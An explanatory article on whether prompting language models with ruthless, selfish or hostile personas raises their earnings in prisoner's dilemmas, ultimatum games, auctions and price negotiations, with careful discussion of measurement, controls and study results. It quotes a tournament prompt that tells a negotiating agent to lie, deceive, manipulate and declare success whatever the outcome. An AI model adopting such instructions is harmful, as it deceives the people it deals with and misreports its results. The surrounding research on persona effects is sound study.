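# Ruthless personas in strategic games: whether language models told to play selfishly earn more

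## What a ruthless persona is, and what it would mean for one to maximize

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play games of strategy. A researcher describes the rules and payoffs in ordinary prose, the model answers with a move, and a script keeps score. Many researchers also begin with a persona prompt, which is text that tells the model what kind of character to be. A ruthless persona is a persona prompt that describes a selfish, competitive, aggressive or hostile player. People who write one usually expect it to raise the model's score. Experimenters have tested this in prisoner's dilemmas, price negotiations and auctions by comparing the model with its baseline, which is the same model in the same game without the persona.

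An unusually pure example of a ruthless persona comes from a tournament at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, ran all the agents on GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), and had every agent bargain with every other. One entrant modelled an agent on Donald Trump and named it after his book, "The Art of the Deal". The prompt instructs the model to secure the best deal "using ruthless tactics" and to "lie, deceive, and manipulate to win at all costs". It then lists nine principles, which include opening with extreme demands, lying about deadlines, issuing ultimatums, and making personal attacks if necessary. The researchers had another model rate every prompt from 0 to 100, and this one scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth.

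The fifth principle is the odd one because it requires the agent to declare success whatever the outcome, which it could do perfectly while selling nothing.

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants shared the hunch behind this prompt and expected a hard-nosed bot to do best. The 157 people who entered both the practice round and the final made their prompts, on average, more dominant and less warm between the two. It remains an open empirical question whether a model with such a prompt earns more money than the same model without it, or mostly just sounds as if it would.

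### What the prompt changes

A persona prompt changes the text that the model continues and leaves its parameters unchanged. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this has so much effect. Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue, and doing this well requires some grasp of how different people talk, what they want and what they do to get it. Anthropic lists heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers among the characters a model learns this way. Further training then settles the model into one character, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. Text at the start of a conversation again changes which character is likely to appear. If it describes a ruthless trader, the most probable next line is one that such a trader would say in a document.

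*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a script. The model starts with a range of possible characters and refines it as the dialogue goes on. The opponent's words and moves therefore shape the character too, and the trader may have changed somewhat by the sixth round of a game.

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, wrote fifteen role prompts and tried them on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The competitive group includes "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain". The selfish group includes "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success above all else" and "a shrewd businessperson". The control prompts describe a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment, or are blank. Phelps and Russell left the numbers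 in the game out of all fifteen prompts so that they could reuse the same characters in different games. The model therefore has to work out which move a cunning strategist would make.

In their set-up, the prisoner's dilemma instructions that follow the persona include the sentence "the object is to earn as much money as possible". The control players get that sentence too, so they already have a maximizer's goal. The persona adds a character to that goal, and any gain over the baseline has to come from the character.

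Other experimenters use far less text. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) give five commercial models a single line such as "You are selfish". *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) changes one adjective, describing the model as either a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker.

### The games

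That last pair of prompts comes from the dictator game, the simplest of the games. One player receives a sum, here $100, and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. The model replies with only a whole number, the dollars it gives away. A player who cares only about money gives zero, though Phelps and Russell note that people seldom do so. Because the recipient cannot respond, the game measures willingness to give, not strategic skill.

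In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Phelps and Russell present it as a choice between two investment projects. If both cooperate, each gets $5 (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets $3 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets $7 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets nothing (the sucker's payoff, S). Defecting earns $7 instead of $5 against a cooperator and $3 instead of $0 against a defector, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, each gets $3 when they could have had $5. Han and colleagues use penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which each player tries to keep low, but the outcomes rank in the same order.

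Defection is no longer dominant when the game is repeated with the same partner, because the partner can respond to a defection in the next round. The classic example of such a partner is tit-for-tat, which usually starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's previous move. The strategy that earns the most now depends on the opponent, and game theorists call it the best response to that opponent. Over six rounds at Phelps and Russell's stakes, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate five times and defect in the last round, when no retaliation can follow. That earns 5 × $5 + $7 = $32. Against a partner who always defects, the best response is to defect every time, which earns 6 × $3 = $18. The textbook argument for defecting in every round when both players know which round is last works backwards from that round. It doesn't apply against tit-for-tat, because it assumes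 that the opponent also reasons backwards.

Price bargaining adds conversation. In the MIT tournament's chair negotiation, the seller can get $40 for a used chair from a furniture store, and the buyer can get a similar chair at a store for $120. If nothing else matters to them, these are also their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The $80 gap is the surplus. A deal at price *p* gives the seller *p* − 40 of it and the buyer 120 − *p*, so at $100 the seller gains $60 and the buyer $20. If the talks end without a deal, called an impasse, both gain nothing. Within a deal, every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer, but a seller who holds out for another $10 risks losing the deal and the whole gain.

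A reservation price can differ from a fallback, since a buyer in a hurry might pay more than the store charges. Vaccaro and colleagues scored their agents against the fallback because it is an objective number, but the agents did not always keep to it. In one transcript, a buyer named AVBotTurboCharged agreed to pay $126 for the chair and a small cushion, although it could have bought a chair at the store for $120.

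In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner's payoff is what the item is worth to her minus what she pays, and the losers get zero. In the first-price version, the winner pays her own bid. Someone who values a lamp at $50 cannot profit by bidding $50, so she has to bid less and accept a greater chance of losing. In the second-price version, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's own value is a dominant strategy. Raising her bid from $50 to $60 changes the result only if the best rival bid lies between the two, and then she pays more than $50 for a $50 lamp. Bidding below $50 saves her nothing when she wins, and it can make her lose a lamp she would have won for less than $50.

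### Selfish, competitive and hostile

"Ruthless" can describe several dispositions that an economist would distinguish. A selfish player cares only about her own payoff. Phelps and Russell quote a persona by the economist John Horton that reads, in full: "You only care about your own payoff." A competitive player wants to beat the other player and will give up money to do it. A hostile player is unpleasant, which is mostly a matter of manner. Hostility doesn't imply any particular move unless someone interprets it as a wish to leave the other player worse off.

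Suppose a player may pick one of three outcomes and the other player has to accept it:

| Option | Player gets | Other gets | Player's lead | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | $10 | −$2 | Selfish player |
| B | $7 | $2 | $5 | Competitive player |
| C | $3 | $0 | $3 | Hostile player who wants to do harm |

Only option A maximizes the player's own payoff. The competitive player gives up a dollar to earn more than the other player, and the hostile player gives up five dollars to leave the other player with nothing.

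Two of the standard games can't reveal this difference. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, everyone in the table would defect, because defecting earns the most, never leaves the defector behind, and leaves the other player with less. They would also all keep the whole $100 in the dictator game. A researcher who sees a model behave "selfishly" in either game therefore learns very little about what it would do elsewhere.

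Selfish, competitive and hostile sellers can act differently when bargaining. Suppose the buyer makes a final offer of $70 for the chair. Accepting gives the seller $30 and the buyer $50. A selfish seller accepts. A competitive seller who is unwilling to finish $20 behind refuses, and so does a hostile seller who would enjoy denying the buyer $50.

Actual persona prompts blend all this together. The ruthless equities trader pursues "personal gain", which is selfish, and enjoys "the thrill of outsmarting others", which is competitive. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, use a prompt for low agreeableness (psychologists' name for the trait that runs from antagonism to cooperation). It consists of seven adjectives, including "very unkind", "very selfish", "very cold" and "very harsh", and only "selfish" refers to the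 player's own interest. Keluskar and colleagues suspect that the list conflates disagreeableness with hostility, and they test it against a neutral paraphrase that describes the same disposition without the hostile words, as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and preferring efficiency over diplomacy. The paraphrase is a useful control for tone but less useful for greed, because it drops the selfishness along with the hostility.

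A player can also want money without being nasty. Another tournament entry, "Therapist 2.0", tells the agent to build rapport above everything else, and then use whatever it learns "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Because a prompt can score high on both, Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as independent traits. An entry titled "Loser", which reads in full "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored zero on each.

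### Performed and effective maximization

Performed maximization means talking or acting like a maximizer without earning more than the baseline. Effective maximization means earning more than the baseline and nearly as much as possible against the same opponents.

A persona can raise a model's earnings without maximizing them. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $115 for the same chair. Without a persona, the model sells it for $75 and gains $35. With the persona, it sells for $80 and gains $40. The persona helps, but the model is not maximizing, because it could have gained $75.

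Aggressive play doesn't by itself show whether a player is maximizing its earnings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which are programs that update probabilities as evidence comes in. The Bayesian agents extracted the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that the other players frequently rejected. Rejected offers can be part of good play if the accepted ones more than make up for them, so a player trying to maximize has to judge how aggressive to be.

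Because developers train language models to imitate text, a model told to be ruthless may reproduce how a ruthless character sounds, such as by issuing ultimatums, without working out which moves would earn the most. To find a best response, it has to estimate what its opponent will do next, and a prompt like "you are a cunning strategist" doesn't supply that estimate. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) offers some support for this worry. When a model had to translate personas into rules of play, the rules hardly varied between personas until the researchers added a personality questionnaire as an intermediate step.

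A persona sometimes changes the moves a model makes, but the new moves can be worse. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) changed the descriptions of the players while holding the payoffs fixed, and the models reached different outcomes.

Imitation can also require real skill. Marks and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" without some grasp of multiplication, or continue many different chess games without having learned the rules. By the same logic, predicting a shrewd trader well could require the model to calculate what the trader would calculate, if it can do the calculation and represents the trader as good at his job. Anthropic also regards it as an open question whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

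## How to tell a change of tone from a gain in earnings

A model that only imitates a shrewd trader's speech can write very similar messages to one that also works out the trader's best move. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure the language of the messages, the moves, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, the payoff, and the payoff as a share of what the best response would have earned against the same opponents.

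### Language, moves and deals

Researchers often have a second language model rate the language, because a large experiment produces more messages than people can read. Keluskar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every passage for questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments. Because this judge belongs to the same family as GPT-4o, one of the models under test, they had Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, repeat the labeling. The two judges agreed 94% of the time on whether a passage contained a disagreement. But disagreements were rare, so the judges would often have agreed by chance by both answering no. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement, was lower, at 0.69.

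A second judge guards against bias toward a judge's own model family, but both judges may still give high ratings to kind words that aren't matched by kind acts. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) found clear cases of this mismatch in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Instead of prompting the model to be altruistic, Sun and Zhang changed its internal activity while it wrote, adding the average difference in that activity between its altruistic and selfish answers. GPT-4.1-mini then rated each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism and extracted the choice. In one game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. At the strongest setting, its altruism rating tripled, but its payment rose by only half.

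When Sun and Zhang steered a model toward forgiveness, the ratings of its answers sometimes moved in the opposite direction from its choices. In a trust game, the other player receives triple whatever the model sends and may return some of it. When the other player had betrayed it before, the steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and favored sending a cautious $30 or so. The judge model rated this as highly forgiving, although the choices became less forgiving as the steering got stronger. Sun and Zhang warn that using one model both to rate answers and to extract choices could be circular. The risk seems smaller for the choices, since anyone can check a dollar amount against the text.

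The ratings in the MIT tournament measure behavior even less directly, because GPT-4.5 scored the prompts and not the conversations that followed. One of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts by hand. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for dominance and 0.78 for warmth, so the scores reflect what entrants wrote reasonably well. However, Vaccaro and colleagues told GPT-4.5 that dominant prompts can involve setting anchors (opening prices meant to pull the final price toward them) and using one's fallback option. These bargaining tactics could raise a price in any tone, so a high dominance score mixes a forceful manner with practical advice.

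Moves are easier to measure because a script can record them. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) has buyers negotiate a refund and tracks, turn by turn, how far they retreat from asking for the full amount. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. This shows that a personality prompt can change the offers as well as the wording.

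A move can suit a persona and still be bad for the player. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on Ludo, a board game that a player wins by bringing all her pieces home. Under its aggressive persona, attacking opponents is "more important than protecting your own pieces or advancing toward home". The designers expected this persona to capture more pieces and bring fewer home, so a model that followed the prompt faithfully could become a worse Ludo player.

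The deal rate is a poor measure of earnings because a seller can close nearly every deal by giving the surplus away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain over a price with simulated buyers and sellers. Where a profitable deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the negotiations and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. The study also included negotiations in which the seller's reservation price was above the buyer's. The simulated side never accepts a loss, so any deal would cost the model money and the right result is no deal.

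### Earnings per negotiation

If an impasse pays nothing, a bargainer's expected earnings follow a simple formula:

*expected earnings = chance of a deal × average surplus captured when there is a deal*

Suppose a seller's reservation price is 40. The baseline closes 80% of its negotiations at an average price of 50. The ruthless persona averages 57 but closes only 30%.

| Seller | Deals closed | Average price | Surplus per deal | Earnings per negotiation |
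|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 50 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Ruthless persona | 30% | 57 | 17 | 5.1 |
| Ruthless persona, breaking even | 47% | 57 | 17 | 8.0 |

The persona earns 70% more per deal but about a third less overall. To match the baseline at a price of 57, it would have to close about 47% of its negotiations (8 ÷ 17). If it can close only 30%, it would need a price of about 67.

The higher price per deal might not even reflect better bargaining. A baseline that meets 100 buyers could sell to 30 of them at a price of 57 and to 50 at 45.80, for an average of 50. The persona could sell to the same 30 buyers at 57 and lose the other 50. Its average price would be 7 higher, although no buyer had paid more. An experimenter who looked only at completed deals would conclude that the persona was the better negotiator. Counting only completed deals also reversed a result in the MIT tournament's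 multi-issue negotiations, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned more points than cold ones overall but fewer in completed deals.

A study should therefore state how it scores impasses. Vaccaro and colleagues scored an impasse as zero in the price negotiations and as 500 points in the multi-issue ones. When an impasse earns 500 points, the formula needs another term, the chance of an impasse times 500, and a negotiator loses less by walking away.

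Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, and two of their models show a smaller version of the trade-off. GLM-5.1 captured 72% of the surplus when it made a deal, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.1 closed 95% of the possible deals, while Claude closed 99%, so they earned almost the same share of the available surplus per negotiation, 0.686 for GLM-5.1 and 0.694 for Claude.

Payoffs also vary a lot between negotiations, especially for a player who usually gets nothing and occasionally gets 17. If every deal in the example closes at the average price, 20 negotiations per condition give the difference of 2.9 a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2, which is too large to rule out luck. With 100 per condition, the standard error falls to about 0.9. Vaccaro and colleagues found that their rankings stabilized after about 200 negotiations per agent, and each agent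 played 392 in every exercise of the final round.

### The payoff as a share of the maximum

To find out how much more a player could have earned, the experimenter needs to know the best response to the same opponents. For a scripted opponent such as tit-for-tat, the experimenter can calculate it by hand. Bargaining is harder, because the best offer depends on what the other side will accept later.

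Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules that govern their simulated opponents, so they could compute a reference strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% as much as that strategy, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. A simple program that closes 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each new offer earned 43%. The MIT tournament ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, so a prompt there could have greatly increased the model's earnings and still left them far below the maximum.

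The reference approximates the best strategy against those simulated opponents, which may behave quite differently from people or other language models. A model with access to the opponent's hidden reservation price, urgency and attitude can beat it. When the opponents are other language models, nobody knows the true best response, but an experimenter can try many strategies against them and use the highest score as a lower bound on the best possible score.

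### Controls

An experimenter can measure a difference in payoffs accurately and still attribute it to the wrong cause. Keluskar and colleagues suspect that hostile words in a persona trigger reactions related to a model's safety training. Paraphrasing the persona in neutral words keeps an experimenter from mistaking such a reaction for the effect of the character. When they paraphrased their hostile list this way, its effects weakened but did not disappear. The same check on a greedy persona would need a neutral paraphrase that still describes greed.

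Keluskar and colleagues also told some bargainers to keep proposing prices but never accept one. A hostile bargainer that closes no deals might be treating its persona as an order to refuse. The deal rate is close to zero in both cases, so it can't show whether this is happening, but the offers can. DeepSeek V3.1 moved off its opening offer in 87% of negotiations when told never to accept and in 47% with the hostile persona.

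Telling a model only to maximize its earnings helps separate the effect of a goal from the effect of a character. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) compares a control that has no personality with a persona that "strives to maximize personal gains" by pressing for quick concessions or by opening with a high anchor. If that persona earned more, the character, the goal or the opening tactic could explain the difference. Researchers could test the goal alone by telling the model only to "earn as much as you can", and the tactic alone by telling it only to "open high".

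Any persona also needs to be tested in several wordings, because a result may appear with one wording and disappear with another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) questions the robustness of persona results in the dictator game for this reason and repeats its test with neutral variations of the prompt. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona in three styles of prompt and measured how often the models changed their answers to moral dilemmas to match a user's opinion. They then checked whether this behavior could predict which answers came from the persona. Depending on the style of prompt, the result ranged from no detectable relationship to a highly significant one.

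The opponents have to stay the same as well, or a persona that happens to meet generous buyers will look profitable. In the MIT tournament every agent met every other agent in both roles, which makes the comparison fair, but the results depend on that field of 197 entrants. Zhang and colleagues give every model the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden reservation prices and the same random numbers behind the opponent's choices. Their opponents still respond to each offer, but by set rules.

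Which agents have the persona also matters. Keluskar and colleagues put the personality prompt before every agent's instructions, so hostile sellers met hostile buyers. Their results can show how mutual hostility affects the chance of a deal, but not how much a single hostile seller would earn from ordinary buyers, which is what someone who writes a ruthless prompt wants to know.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who had told Claude in an interview how much to ask for each item and how to negotiate. Someone who wants a tough agent may also name a higher price, so Anthropic had to correct for asking price to avoid mistaking its effect for that of the tough instructions. But if the model chooses its own opening price, a persona may work by making it open higher, and fixing the price would remove that real effect. It is safest to run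 the game both with a fixed opening price and with one the model chooses.

The employees also chose their agents' styles, and people who choose different styles may differ in what they sell and how much they want to sell it. Random assignment keeps such differences from systematically skewing the comparison. In two of the four runs, Anthropic assigned the models at random, giving each participant an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore has stronger evidence about the effect of the model than about the effect of the style.

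The same weakness affects the MIT results, because the main regressions include each prompt's warmth and dominance but nothing else about it. A person who thinks to mention rapport in a prompt may also write better advice on when to walk away. Researchers have little excuse for leaving this question open with language models, because they can replay the same negotiation with and without the persona at little cost.

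### The ceiling problem

A persona can add little to earnings if the baseline already plays for money, as it does in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma. The same is true of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which pairs players with different personalities but tells them all to minimize penalties.

The baseline may also be close to the highest possible payoff. Without steering, Sun and Zhang's model gave away an average of $15 in the dictator game, so a perfectly selfish persona could only raise what it kept from $85 to $100. Ordinary prompts urging self-interest produced altruism ratings much like those with no prompt. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that it may not represent selfishness as the opposite of altruism, in which case their measure would not detect it. Their steering results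 partly support the second explanation, since steering the model strongly away from altruism made it offer more money in two games.

If a ruthless persona makes no difference to earnings in a game like this, it may be unable to raise them, or they may already have been as high as they could go. Testing the model with neither the goal nor the persona, with each alone, and with both would help to separate these explanations. If the persona raises earnings when the goal is absent but adds nothing when it is present, the persona was probably an indirect way of stating the goal. The experimenter should also choose a game in which baseline earnings fall well short of the maximum. Zhang and colleagues' negotiations qualify, since even the best models earned only about three quarters as much as the reference strategy.

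None of this helps if the model misunderstands the payoffs. In one Vietnamese version of the penalty game, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have misread the size of the numbers and maximized its penalties. A researcher who saw only the moves might have mistaken this error for a personality trait.

### Setting warmth and dominance by number

Most ruthless personas change several things at once. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a more controlled method that treats personality as a pair of settings. They borrow the interpersonal circumplex, a psychological framework that describes how people behave toward each other on two independent scales, warmth and dominance. Warmth is attention to the other person and the relationship, and dominance is the pursuit of one's own interests and positions. A researcher gives an agent a target on each scale, such as 50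 out of 100 for both, and varies the targets in small steps to see how earnings change. The researcher can set the targets through a prompt, examples, or further training.

This would allow a direct test of whether coldness raises earnings. A typical ruthless persona combines high dominance with low warmth. A researcher could hold dominance at 90, raise warmth from 10 to 90, and measure the payoff. If the payoff stayed flat or rose, coldness would have contributed nothing to it. Vaccaro and Curhan also want to vary the other side's personality at the same time, since a dominant agent may do well against a submissive one and badly against another dominant one. Another experiment they propose switches an agent from warm to dominant partway through a negotiation.

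Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behavior as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that another model may respond differently to the same setting. The warmth and dominance scales also don't distinguish a selfish seller from a hostile one, since both could score high on dominance and low on warmth.

Checking that an agent has the intended personality is harder than setting the numbers. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest giving the agents personality questionnaires, having people rate their behavior, and analyzing what they write. Questionnaires are the least convincing of these, because Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that an agreeable persona made a model report being much more agreeable with every style of prompt, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on its behavior. For a negotiator, a better check would be to record its opening offer, how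 much it concedes after each refusal, and the worst price it accepts.

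## Whether selfish personas change the choices models make

Phelps and Russell tried their fifteen role prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. The model is long out of date, but they compared the personas with a baseline, which some newer experiments don't do. To keep the results from depending on presentation, they paired each role with 30 random combinations of details, such as writing the prompt in capitals, calling the partner "she", or listing defection first. This gave 450 simulated participants, 90 in each of five groups. Each played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of four scripted partners: one that always defected, one that always cooperated, and two that played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. They also instructed the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", so ignoring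 the persona meant disobeying an instruction.

| Persona group | Rounds of cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Share given away, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |

The groups ranked in the same order in both games, but the selfish personas had a much larger effect in the dictator game. Compared with the control group, they reduced donations by almost three quarters and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by only about a quarter.

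The dictator game needs no strategy, so a model told to be selfish can simply give nothing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same description doesn't determine the move. A cunning strategist might cooperate for several rounds with a partner who reciprocates, and Phelps and Russell expected selfish players to build trust in order to exploit it later. A cooperation rate of 41% is therefore not necessarily a failure to play the role. The 34% rate for competitive players is harder to reconcile with their role, because Phelps and Russell expected them to defect almost regardless of the partner.

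Cooperation also varied widely around these averages. The competitive players cooperated at most once in half of their games, so a minority of very cooperative games pulled their average up to 34%. Selfish players ranged from constant defection to nearly constant cooperation. About 10% of the prisoner's dilemma games are missing because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. The missing share was 14% in the competitive group, 4% in the cooperative group and 15% in the control group, so ruthless wording probably wasn't the main cause.

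### Adapting to the partner

A constant cooperator and a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation behave identically until the player first defects. After that, only the tit-for-tat partner retaliates, so a player who wants money should treat the two differently.

The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cooperated more with tit-for-tat than with the unconditional cooperator when it had a ruthless persona. The odds of cooperation (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were 1.6 times as high against tit-for-tat in the selfish group and twice as high in the competitive group. The control group treated the two partners about the same. This is the best sign in the experiment of a persona producing strategy, since the model took advantage of a partner that never retaliated and was more careful with one that did. But the March and November versions showed no clear difference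 between the partners.

In the November version, the newest of the three, selfish players mostly defected whoever their partner was, and they adjusted less to the partner than control players did. The control players' odds of cooperating with a constant defector were about a third of their odds with a tit-for-tat partner who opened with cooperation. For selfish players, the ratio was about two thirds, and the difference between partners was not significant under Phelps and Russell's strict test.

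Selfish players in every version failed to clearly distinguish a constant defector from a tit-for-tat partner who opened with defection. One cooperative move leads the tit-for-tat partner to cooperate in the next round but gains nothing against the constant defector. A player who never cooperates sees the same history from both partners, so it cannot learn which one it is facing.

### Dark personalities in the ultimatum game

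The ultimatum game is a dictator game with a veto. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, gave 17 open models €40 to divide. The models could either split it evenly or keep €32 and offer €8. Their personas were based on the "dark factor", a psychological measure of how far people put their own interests above other people's. The five levels range from someone who prioritizes "fairness and cooperation over personal gain" to someone who acts "ruthlessly" and "may even derive satisfaction from the suffering of others".

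Fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest, with the steepest drop between the second level (77%) and the third (42%). They fell for all 17 models, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.2, Dolphin 3 and the smallest DeepSeek model still offered an even split more than half the time at the highest level. Among 2,079 human proposers who took a questionnaire for the same trait, fair offers fell from 90% to 34%, a smaller drop than the models' average.

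Some of this large effect comes from the set-up, which nearly dictated the choice. The models had only two splits to choose from, and the prompt explained that the trait means putting one's own utility first, then asked for the answer that someone with that personality would typically give. The 91% also comes from a persona told to be fair, so the 74-point fall overstates how much a ruthless prompt would change a model that already makes some greedy offers.

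A responder who faces the greedy split chooses between €8 and nothing, so anyone who cares only about money accepts. Acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest dark level to 92% at the middle one, as expected from a more selfish persona, but fell to 75% at the highest level.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less to responders because their payoffs are so clear. That could explain no change across levels, but not a rise followed by a fall. The wording of the prompts explains the pattern better. The middle level describes someone who balances interests and occasionally maximizes their own utility. The highest level adds cruelty, and a cruel responder can give up €8 to deprive the proposer of €32. If this is what happened, the most ruthless persona made some models less selfish in the economist's sense, because hostility led them to refuse money. However, the average combines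 very uneven behavior, with five models accepting every offer at every level.

A greedy proposal also doesn't show whether the proposer has considered the responder's veto. The greedy split earns more on average than the even split only if the responder accepts it more than 62.5% of the time (20 ÷ 32), so a selfish player who expected a lower acceptance rate would offer half. The models chose the greedy split more often as their personas got darker, but the experiment didn't vary how likely the responder was to reject, so it can't show whether they were weighing that risk or imitating greed.

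### Models that reverse the persona

The newer commercial models in Han and colleagues' experiment often shifted their choices in the opposite direction from their instructions. Each of six models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and one line in the prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish. No player knew its partner's persona. Han and colleagues ran 12,000 games in five languages. They also multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but does not change any best response.

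Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cooperated in 7.2% of rounds when the prompt called it cooperative and in 79.8% when the prompt called it selfish. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also cooperated more under the selfish prompt at every payoff scale, but by a smaller margin. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when "selfish" replaces "cooperative". A negative number means the model cooperated less when called selfish, as most people would expect.

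| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −58 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +46 | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +22 | −21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +14 | −2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +44 | +30 |
| Qwen3 235B | +91 | +68 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the persona throughout. With the larger penalties, two other models also followed it, while GPT-5.4 Nano hardly reacted and Qwen and Grok did the opposite.

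Han and colleagues think the story in the prompt is the most likely reason for the complete reversals, though they make no firm claim. The game takes place in a criminal interrogation, and the prompt doesn't make clear whom a cooperative suspect cooperates with. She could help her accomplice by staying silent, or help the police by informing on him. Game theorists count only the first as cooperation. The moves are labelled Option A and Option B, so a model has to work out from the penalties which one means staying silent and which means informing. Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police and "selfish" to mean staying silent. A version of the game with the same penalties but no police would test this explanation.

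The story can't fully explain these reversals, because it stays the same at every scale, yet three other models acted against the persona only when the penalties were tiny. The switch can be abrupt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 58 points more as a selfish player than as a cooperative one when the largest possible penalty was 1, but 12 points less when it was 2.5. Decimal formatting doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for this model, because writing the numbers with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by only about one point.

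For some models, the persona also mattered less than details that should be irrelevant. Grok's overall cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale of the penalties. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English and 47% in Arabic, while changing its persona moved the rate by about five points. Language may not explain the whole gap, because the Arabic prompt lists penalties but gives the player's goal as maximizing a reward. The Chinese prompt has the same flaw.

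### Penalties that look like prizes

That flaw suggests another possible reason for the reversed personas. If both players choose Option A, each gets a penalty of 6, and if both choose Option B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. A player who wants a low number should choose A whatever the partner does, so A is defection and B is cooperation.

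If a model mistakes the penalties for prizes, option B becomes the greedy choice. It earns 10 against a partner who chooses A, rather than the 6 that option A would earn, and 2 against a partner who chooses B, rather than 0. Two cooperative players would both choose A and earn 6 each. By the researchers' count, a model that made this mistake and followed its persona would cooperate when it was selfish and defect when it was cooperative, which is what Qwen did.

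The faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts cannot fully explain the reversal. Even if the selfish Qwen chose B in every Arabic and Chinese round, it must have chosen B in about 66% of rounds in the other three languages to reach 79.8% overall. By the same arithmetic, the cooperative Qwen chose B in at most 12% of rounds in those three languages. So the reversal also occurs in languages where the prompt correctly asks for low penalties, and Qwen would have had to misread a clear instruction. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the moves correctly, but they note that this check doesn't test whether the models understood the dilemma.

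Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have made this kind of mistake in Vietnamese, misreading its penalties, in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. That earlier paper, by largely the same team, also used these numbers with GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A player who maximizes its penalties chooses B every time, which the researcher's script records as perfect cooperation. If Claude had been playing a selfish persona, the persona would have seemed to fail, even though the model was pursuing its own interest and had only mistaken larger penalties for better results.

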